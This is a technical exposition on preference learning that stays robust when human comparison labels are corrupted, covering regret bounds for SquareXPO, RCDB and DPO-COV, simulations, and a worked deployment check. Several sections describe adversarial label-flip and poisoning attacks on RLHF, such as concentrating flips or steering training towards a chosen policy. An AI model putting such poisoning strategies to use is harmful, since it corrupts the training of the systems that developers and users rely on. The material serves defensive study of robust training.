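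loss(π) − loss(π*) + log(|Π|/δ) + nη².

The loss is the summed squared error on the received labels. The lemma allows each pair to depend on earlier labels, as the self-normalised inequality did for linear rewards. The lemma holds for all policies at once, so it holds for the policy the learner picks after seeing the labels.

The term nη² comes from a short calculation. Let m be the average of the label that the learner actually receives for a pair. As in the offline analysis, it differs from h* by at most 2η. The expected loss of predicting h, minus that of predicting h*, is (h − m)² − (h* − m)². Hence

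(h − m)² = difference in expected loss + (h* − m)² ≤ difference in expected loss + 4η².

In the earlier example, 10% corruption lowers a's win rate from 65% to 58.5%. This shifts the average label by 0.13, whose square is only 0.017. The term log(|Π|/δ) accounts for random variation in the labels.

### Coverability

The lemma limits errors on past comparisons, but the next policy may generate responses that earlier policies rarely produced. The effect of this shift depends on the coverability of Π. Each distribution μ over responses has a largest ratio π(a|x)/μ(a|x) across all prompts x, responses a and policies π in Π. Coverability, written Cov below, is the smallest value of this maximum over all choices of μ. A smaller Cov means that a single source of data could better cover everything the candidate policies might generate.

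An easier way to compute coverability is to take the highest probability that any candidate policy gives each response to a prompt, and add these up. For example, if three policies each give a different response 80% probability and the other two responses 10% each, the coverability is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If the probabilities are instead 40% and 30% each, it is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

Coverability does not depend on the reference policy. In the two-response problem where ordinary online DPO fails, coverability is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy generates the better response. For text in general, the upper limit is the number of possible responses, which is too large to be useful. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so the guarantee is informative only if the candidate policies generate similar responses.

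### The theorem

Let rewards lie between 0 and R, and let V be an upper limit on the size of τ·log(π/π_ref) for every policy in Π. The theorem also assumes that π* belongs to Π. If it does not, the bound gains a term for the approximation error. With labels corrupted at rate η and no privacy noise, the best policy that SquareXPO produces in T rounds has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a shortfall in J of at most order

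(V + R) · e^(2R) · log T · √Cov · (√(log(|Π|T/δ)/T) + η).

The proof has three steps:

1. Split the shortfall of each policy into two parts. One is negative if the policy is optimistic, which means that it makes the reference policy's responses less likely than π* does. The other is the amount by which the policy overstates the advantage of its own responses over the reference policy's.
2. Use the fact that the policy minimises the objective, so it scores at least as well as π*. The lemma turns this into a limit on optimism and past prediction errors together.
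3. Use coverability to carry the limit over from past pairs to new ones. This plays the role of the elliptical potential lemma.

Write M for (V + R)e^(2R) and L for log(|Π|T/δ). Apart from constants, factors of log T and a smaller term, the result is

shortfall ≤ (γ/τ)·M²·Cov + (τ/γ)·(L/T + η²).

The best γ makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then 2M·√Cov·√(L/T + η²). More labels shrink L/T but not η², so the square root leaves an error floor proportional to η.

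Any method that must maximise the reward itself has a floor of this order. If one response is better than another by 0.02 and η = 1%, an adversary can make each win exactly half of their comparisons. The learner then cannot tell which response is better, and loses 0.01 on average.

If the labels also pass through randomised response, the statistical term grows by a factor of (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). The corruption term grows by the same factor only if the corruption happens after the randomisation. The learner does not need to know which happens first.

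### Does the learner need to know η?

The squared error does not contain η, and Weng and colleagues note that their offline method does not require knowing it, but the choice of γ in the online proof depends on η. If an operator tunes γ for a guess ḡ that is too high, the bound above has ḡ in place of η. If ḡ is too low, the corruption term becomes η²/√(L/T + ḡ²). In a very long run with a true rate of 3%, a guess of 1% gives 0.10 before the other factors, compared with 0.06 for the correct value. This guarantee weakens gradually as the guess gets worse, whereas RCDB's guarantee may no longer hold if its threshold is too low.

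Tuning γ for no corruption is riskier because the corruption term becomes η²·√(T/L), which grows with T. With L = 100 and η = 1%, it equals 0.01 after a million rounds and 0.1 after 100 million.

### Reading the bound in numbers

With R = V = 1 and Cov = 10, the factor in front of the brackets is about 47 without log T, so 1% corruption adds 0.47 to the bound, on a reward range of 1. Including log T for 10,000 rounds raises that contribution to 4.3, which exceeds the reward range and makes the bound uninformative.

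The statistical part of the bound also grows with the number of candidate policies, |Π|. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, log|Π| is about 11 billion, so this part falls below 1 only after about 11 billion labels. For log-linear policies with d features, a much smaller term of order d replaces log|Π|.

The factor e^(2R) is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. It partly reflects a real difficulty. As in multi-step tasks with a fixed reference, the comparisons become one-sided as the learner improves, and the same amount of corruption then shifts the estimated gap more. If two responses are equally good, replacing 1% of votes with votes for one of them shifts the estimated gap by 0.02. If the true gap is 4, replacing 1% of votes with votes for the worse response lowers the win rate from 98.2% to 97.2% and the estimated gap by 0.45.

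The rest comes from a loose step in the proof, which multiplies by e^(2R) to convert errors in win probability into errors in reward, although the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a gap of R is about e^(−R). Treating differences above and below 1 separately gives a conversion factor of order (V + R)e^R. At R = 5, this reduces the exponential part of the factor from about 22,000 to about 150.

### Which attacks the guarantee covers

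The main theorem assumes an oblivious adversary, but Weng and colleagues remark that the online proof still works if the bad distribution depends on the past. This covers an attacker who watches the learner and waits until a good response is about to be displaced. Such an attacker can still corrupt the next label only with probability η.

In the Huber model, the adversary also does not react to the person's actual answer. The strong adversary of Ni and Lai does, and it can save its flips for the rounds it chooses. The calculation behind the lemma shows that the damage comes from saving flips. If the chance of a flip, given the past and the pair, never exceeds η, the average label moves by at most 2η, even if the adversary reads the answer first.

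With 10,000 comparisons of the toy pair and a corruption level of 1%, Huber corruption moves the average label by 0.013 in every round, and the squared shifts add up to about 1.7. A strong adversary with 100 flips can instead reverse every vote for *a* until its budget runs out, which takes about 154 rounds. This moves the average label by 1.3 in those rounds, and the squared shifts add up to about 260. In general, C concentrated flips can contribute order C to the squared error instead of C²/T. The same argument gives a floor of order √(C/T), or 10% here, instead of C/T, or 1%.

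### The final policy and the cost of training

The theorem concerns the best policy produced during the run, and we need the true values of J to identify it. Xie and colleagues suggest using validation data for this, but an adversary may falsify validation labels too. Picking a policy at random from the run avoids the problem, as it did for regret bounds, because the proof bounds the policies' average shortfall.

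The result does not bound dueling regret, which counts both responses, because SquareXPO shows a response from the reference policy in every round. If those responses are worse than the best by 0.5 on average, they add 5,000 to regret over 10,000 rounds, with or without an adversary. The method is therefore better suited to a company that pays annotators than to one that learns from live users.

The theorem also assumes that the learner minimises its objective exactly in every round. Xie and colleagues note that the exploration term makes the objective non-convex even for log-linear policies, and expect the minimisation to become harder as τ shrinks. The squared error of a sigmoid is also non-convex. Weng and colleagues' experiments compare loss functions on private labels and do not include SquareXPO, so they provide no evidence about how well approximate training would work.

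### Why square loss, and what happens with log loss

DPO and XPO use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigned to the observed label. Log loss has no upper limit, so Weng and colleagues switch to square loss, to which one label can add at most 4.

The difference is greatest when a label contradicts a confident prediction. At an implied gap of 5, a vote for the supposedly worse response produces a gradient that lowers the gap, with magnitude 0.99 under log loss and 0.05 under square loss. Such a vote therefore has almost no effect under square loss. This is useful if the vote is false, but if the policy is confidently wrong, honest votes have just as little effect and training may stall.

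Weng and colleagues leave it open whether log loss has a guarantee under Huber corruption. There is already one for a related kind of corruption. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add a shift ξ_t to the reward gap that the person perceives in round t. Their online method, DPO-COV, combines log loss, an exploration term and a penalty for long answers. With the length penalty included in the objective, its shortfall is at most of order

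e^R · log T · √(Cov · (log(|Π|T/δ) + sum of |ξ_t|)/T),

where |Π| stands for the suitably counted number of candidate reward functions.

DPO-COV also includes a correction for each label, with a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. For every penalty weight the theorem allows, the paper's formula makes all the corrections zero, so the theorem is a result about ordinary log loss with exploration.

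Chen and colleagues' DPO-COV has a floor equal to the square root of the average shift. A shift of 0.04 in every round changes each preference probability by at most 1%. Ignoring the other factors in the bounds, the floor is then 0.2 for DPO-COV and 0.01 for SquareXPO. However, DPO-COV's bound assumes a limit only on the total shift, so it also allows large shifts in a few rounds. Like SquareXPO, DPO-COV needs an estimate of the corruption to set the weight of the exploration term.

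The average-loss calculation suggests that, under Huber corruption, log loss could have a floor proportional to η rather than √η. For log loss, the term that replaces 4η² is at most η²/κ, where κ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest reward gap, R. The floor would then be larger than the one for square loss by a factor of roughly 1/√κ, which is about 12 for R = 5. A full proof would also have to control the random variation of the loss.

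### Stronger penalties and offline defences

A strong penalty makes J less sensitive to errors. J is flat near its maximum, so a small reward error e lowers it by only about e²/τ. Weng and colleagues use this to derive a faster rate for large τ, in which the statistical term shrinks as 1/(τT). Their printed formula also divides the corruption term by T, which would make corruption harmless in a long run. Their lemma does not support this, because corruption contributes nη² over n rounds, which leaves a term of order η²/τ that does not shrink as T grows.

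The example of two responses that differ by 0.02 confirms this floor. If the reference policy produces both equally often and τ = 0.1, a learner that cannot tell them apart loses about 0.0005 in J, however many labels it collects. The floor is lower than η only when τ is larger than η, and a large τ also keeps the policy close to the reference policy. For private labels, Wu and colleagues prove that regret in J can grow as slowly as log T, but they assume randomised response is the only source of false labels.

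*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) defends offline DPO against an attacker who chooses at most K labels to flip. For log-linear policies, flipping a pair's label changes the loss gradient by a fixed vector proportional to the pair's feature difference. Before training, the defender can therefore compute how much damage each flip could do, and removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most. Like uncertainty weighting, this rule does not use the labels.

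Removing pairs also discards honest information. The paper's explicit bound on the total gradient error adds this loss to the effect of the remaining flips, and the sum is never smaller than the corresponding bound for ordinary DPO. The defence helps only if the discarded pairs agree with the rest of the data. The guarantee limits the distance to the policy that DPO would have learned from clean labels, and that policy may itself be poor if the dataset has bad coverage.

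## Testing a learner and checking its guarantee

The constants in these proofs are usually so large that the bounds are not useful for runs of realistic length. Simulations can partly make up for this because the experimenter knows the true reward, and can therefore measure regret exactly and check whether the confidence set contains the true reward, which an operator with real users cannot do. But unlike a guarantee, which covers every case that its assumptions allow, a simulation covers only the problems and attacks that the experimenter tried.

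### Four attacks on RCDB

Di and colleagues tested RCDB on a problem with five features and 32 responses. They drew θ at random, scaled it to length 2, and generated labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, and they averaged the regret over ten runs. The adversary had 45 flips, which is √T rounded up, or about 2% of the labels. It used them in one of four ways:

- It flips the first 45 labels.
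- It flips each label with a fixed probability until the budget runs out.
- It flips only labels that favour the truly better response, until the budget runs out.
- It picks one inferior response and makes it win all its comparisons, until the budget runs out.

The third attack is more damaging than the first because the adversary flips only honest votes for a, so no flip is wasted. In the toy pair, the first attack lowers a's win rate to 35% for 45 rounds, while the third lowers it to zero for about 69 rounds.

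RCDB had lower regret than three unprotected learners under all four attacks. One of them, MaxPairUCB, selects pairs by the same rule as RCDB, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of the weights. Another, CoLSTIM by Bengs and colleagues, was the strongest competitor under the first two attacks and the easiest to mislead with the fourth. Di and colleagues tuned the unprotected learners separately for each attack, which an operator could not do in practice. RCDB's settings depended only on C, although here it was given the exact value of C. In a second experiment, Di and colleagues used the first attack and raised the budget in steps from 20 flips to 200. Regret grew roughly linearly with C, as the theorem predicts, and RCDB's stayed the lowest.

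The responses and their features were the same in every round, so the experiment did not test how RCDB performs when prompts change. None of the attacks held back its flips until the learner was about to abandon a good response. The results are evidence that weighting helps, but the run was too short to test the regret bound. With κ = 0.018, each of the bound's two terms is about 12,700 before constants and logarithms, so their sum exceeds the largest possible regret of 16,000 and any learner would have satisfied the bound.

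### When ignoring corruption looks better

Ni and Lai also checked the confidence sets. In their two-step task, the learner picks one of nine controllers, and chance then produces one of four outcomes. The reward has two features, and the objective is the average over the worst 20% of episodes. They compared three learners:

- The weighted learner uses uncertainty weights and allows for C flips.
- The unweighted learner gives every label full weight and enlarges its confidence set by the crude ceiling for C flips.
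- The nominal learner assumes that every label is honest.

They ran ten trials of 6,000 episodes and gave all the learners the same random numbers in each trial, so that differences in luck would not decide the comparison. The table gives the mean final regret for C = 20, as a range over four attacks adapted from Di and colleagues.

| | Weighted learner | Unweighted learner |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | 2,603 to 2,700 | 5,367 to 5,505 |
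| Unknown dynamics | 3,559 to 3,630 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

With known dynamics, the weighted learner had lower regret in all ten trials under every attack. If the two learners were equally good, the chance of this result under any one attack would be about one in a thousand. Learning the dynamics added between 890 and 977 to the weighted learner's regret.

The type of attack changed the weighted learner's mean regret by less than 4%. This suggests that most of the regret came from the caution both learners need in order to tolerate 20 flips, and little from the false labels. The crude ceiling also puts the unweighted learner at a disadvantage.

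Ni and Lai then varied C under the attack that flips only correct labels. The weighted learner again had lower regret than the unweighted one in every trial with C above zero, and both learners' sets always contained the truth. The nominal learner sometimes had lower regret than both over 6,000 episodes. But with known dynamics, its sets contained the truth throughout only eight of the ten trials at C = 60, and throughout none at C = 80, when about 1.3% of the labels were false. With unknown dynamics, the count was eight at C = 40 and zero from C = 60 upwards.

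A learner can choose correctly even if its confidence set excludes the true gap, as long as the set still identifies the better option. In the toy pair, a is better than b by 0.6. Suppose false labels lower the estimated gap to 0.3, and the nominal learner's margin of error is 0.2. Its confidence set runs from 0.1 to 0.5, which excludes the true gap, but a is better at every value in it, so the learner settles on a and loses nothing. A cautious learner with a margin of 1 has a set from −0.7 to 1.3. That set contains the true gap, but it also includes negative gaps, where b is better, so the learner keeps comparing a with b and loses 0.6 each time.

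Now suppose the attack pushes the estimate to −0.3. The nominal learner's range becomes −0.5 to −0.1, so it chooses b and loses 1.2 in every later round. The cautious learner's range, −1.3 to 0.7, still contains the true value, and it keeps collecting labels that can correct the error. Low regret in one simulation is therefore no evidence that a guarantee holds, because how well the nominal learner does depends on the attack and the task. Ni and Lai's task also includes controllers that an optimistic learner is likely to choose, so wide confidence sets add a lot of regret.

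Ten trials are too few to verify a small failure probability. A set that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of passing all ten. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, an experimenter needs 59 trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to the simulated attack.

Ni and Lai's explicit bound is the smaller of the largest possible regret and a formula with constants. For rewards between −1 and 1 and the settings of this experiment, the largest possible regret is 12,000, and the first term of the formula alone is about 150,000. The bound is therefore 12,000, which is correct but obvious without a theorem. The experiment also avoided the theorem's main computational difficulty. The task was small enough for Ni and Lai to find the optimistic plan by listing all the policies, which nobody could do for a software agent.

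### Measuring how fast regret grows

Cheng and colleagues checked their theory for fading corruption against the growth rate of regret in simulations. They used a strongly concave reward over a five-dimensional ball, with 100,000 rounds and five trials per setting. On a log-log plot, regret of order T^ρ eventually appears as a line with slope ρ. For every ρ from 0.5 to just below 1, the slope they estimated for RoSMID was below ρ, as the theorem predicts.

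RoSMID and DBGD also ran without being given ρ, at ρ = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, and the estimated slopes were below 1 for both. RoSMID performed best, but Sparring, an older heuristic with no guarantee, came close. Doubler, which has a guarantee for a different link function, performed worst. A proof is therefore a poor predictor of which learner will do best in a simulation, especially when the simulation breaks one of the proof's assumptions.

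Cheng and colleagues estimated each slope from the last 1% of the rounds. Over such a short stretch, the slope is approximately

number of rounds × current loss per round / total regret so far.

A learner that lost 10,000 early on and has lost 0.05 in every round since then has a total regret of 15,000 after 100,000 rounds. Its slope on a log-log plot is 5,000/15,000, or 0.33, even though its regret is growing linearly with the number of rounds, T. A tester should also plot the current loss per round, which keeps falling if regret grows more slowly than T.

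The simulation cannot test the size of the regret bound, because the bound's constant contains the reciprocal of the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest reward difference. The rewards of two actions can differ by as much as 200, where the slope is about 10⁻⁸⁷ and its reciprocal is about 10⁸⁷.

### False labels and language models

Weng and colleagues tested language models with falsified labels, but only offline. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of human safety judgements, and selected 1,697 pairs in which exactly one response was safe. They trained GPT2-large, a small older language model, first on the safe responses and then on 1,442 comparisons, using three loss functions, including the square loss in SquareXPO. Randomised response with ε = 0.5 flipped each label with probability 38%. A larger language model judged the results on 170 held-out prompts.

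| Loss function | Win rate against the model before preference training |
|---|---|
| Log loss adjusted for the known flip rate | 61.5% ± 2.8 |
| Debiased log loss | 62.0% ± 2.5 |
| Square loss | 61.6% ± 2.3 |

The ranges are standard deviations over five runs with different random flips. Five runs are too few to detect differences smaller than roughly three percentage points. A similar experiment on 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial risk gave win rates of about 64% to 66%.

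All three losses evidently work under heavy random noise. By the formula for randomised response, 1,442 labels with this flip rate contain about as much information as 86 unflipped ones. But Weng and colleagues set the corruption rate to zero, so there was no adversary, and the learner knew the flip rate. The model also never chose which comparisons to request. The experiment therefore doesn't test SquareXPO's exploration or its tolerance of adversarial labels.

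The online experiment by Asghari and colleagues has the opposite limitation, because the model chose its comparisons but no adversary falsified the answers. Even with both results, we could not predict what happens when an attacker uses false labels to influence which comparison the model chooses next.

Poisoning experiments provide more direct evidence of deliberate attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites several in which adding false comparisons or flipping existing labels damaged offline RLHF. In one line of work, the attacker flips a small, carefully chosen subset of labels to steer training towards a policy it wants. These attackers work on a finished dataset, as in Mandal and colleagues' offline theory, so the results do not show what an attacker could do to a live service.

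### Checking a guarantee for one deployment

Suppose a chat service plans to collect 100,000 comparisons from its users and expects 0.5% of the labels to be false. It generates sixteen candidate responses per prompt and describes each with ten fixed features. A supplier offers RCDB and describes it as provably robust. The operator can check this claim by examining the adversary, the corruption budget, the kind of loss, the slope of the link function, the size of the bound and the computation.

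An attacker who votes through ordinary accounts sees both responses before voting. Guarantees that require the adversary to act before the learner chooses, including those of Agarwal and colleagues and of Saha and Gaillard, therefore do not apply. RCDB's strong adversary covers these attackers. It is somewhat more powerful than they are, because it can see the honest vote before replacing it and a real attacker cannot.

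The expected number of false labels is 0.5% of 100,000, or 500. The usual default threshold, √T, is 316, so RCDB would have no guarantee with that default. The operator needs an enforceable limit on false labels, such as 600 if attackers control at most twelve accounts with 50 votes each.

Measuring the false-label rate directly is harder. The operator could mix in test comparisons in which 98% of honest users choose the same response. With 1,000 of these, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.44 percentage points, nearly as large as the 0.5 points the operator is trying to detect. Attackers can also answer the obvious comparisons honestly and give false labels only on the others.

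Every response reaches a user, so the guarantee must limit regret, as RCDB's does.

The operator then needs a value for κ, which is 0.105 in the optimistic case B = 1, or 0.0099 if some responses win 99% of their comparisons (B = 2.3).

The table compares RCDB's bound with the largest possible regret, 4BT, for a tolerance threshold of 600. The rows with constants use λ = 1 and a 5% failure probability.

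| Version of the bound | Bound | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| B = 1, without constants or logarithms | 87,000 | 400,000 |
| B = 2.3, without constants or logarithms | 930,000 | 920,000 |
| B = 1, with the published constants | 16 million | 400,000 |
| B = 1, with a tighter radius and tighter logarithms | 5.6 million | 400,000 |

The first row gives only a scaling estimate, in which the bound beats the trivial one after about 17,000 rounds. With the published constants, the bound becomes informative after about 14 million rounds, provided that the attackers supply no more than 600 false labels in total. If they continue to supply 0.5% of the labels, the bound never becomes informative, because the corruption term alone adds more than 100 to it per round, while the learner can lose at most 4 in any round.

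The computation is manageable with sixteen responses and ten features, but the guarantee no longer applies if the service also retrains the language model that produces the features.

The supplier's claim is therefore true in a narrow sense. The theorem shows how regret scales with T and C, but it does not rule out the worst possible outcome for this run.

If the service paid annotators, it could accept poor responses during training and use SquareXPO, whose bound applies to the final policy. If it assigns each comparison at random and malicious annotators receive 0.5% of them, the chance of a false label is at most 0.5% in every round, as Huber corruption requires. This condition fails if attackers can choose when to vote.

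With rewards between 0 and 1, V = 1, coverability 10 and a log-linear policy with ten features, the statistical term is 0.73 and the corruption term is 0.23, ignoring constants and the factor log T. Their sum, 0.97, is barely below 1, the most by which the reference policy can fall short of the best policy. Including log T multiplies the sum by more than 11. More labels cannot make this bound useful, because the corruption term stays proportional to η and log T keeps growing.

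These figures also use an optimistically low value of e^(2R). With R = 1, no response can win more than 73% of its comparisons. Allowing a 95% win rate requires R = 2.9, which raises e^(2R) from 7 to about 360. The service would also have to minimise SquareXPO's non-convex objective exactly in every round.

Neither theorem gives a usable number, so the operator should simulate the planned run before launch, with the same number of features, rounds and candidate responses. The simulations should include one adversary that uses its whole budget of false labels early and another that waits until a good response is about to lose its place. The operator can then raise that budget until regret becomes unacceptable or the confidence set stops containing the truth. If either happens below 600 false labels, the service needs stricter limits on its accounts or a more cautious learner.
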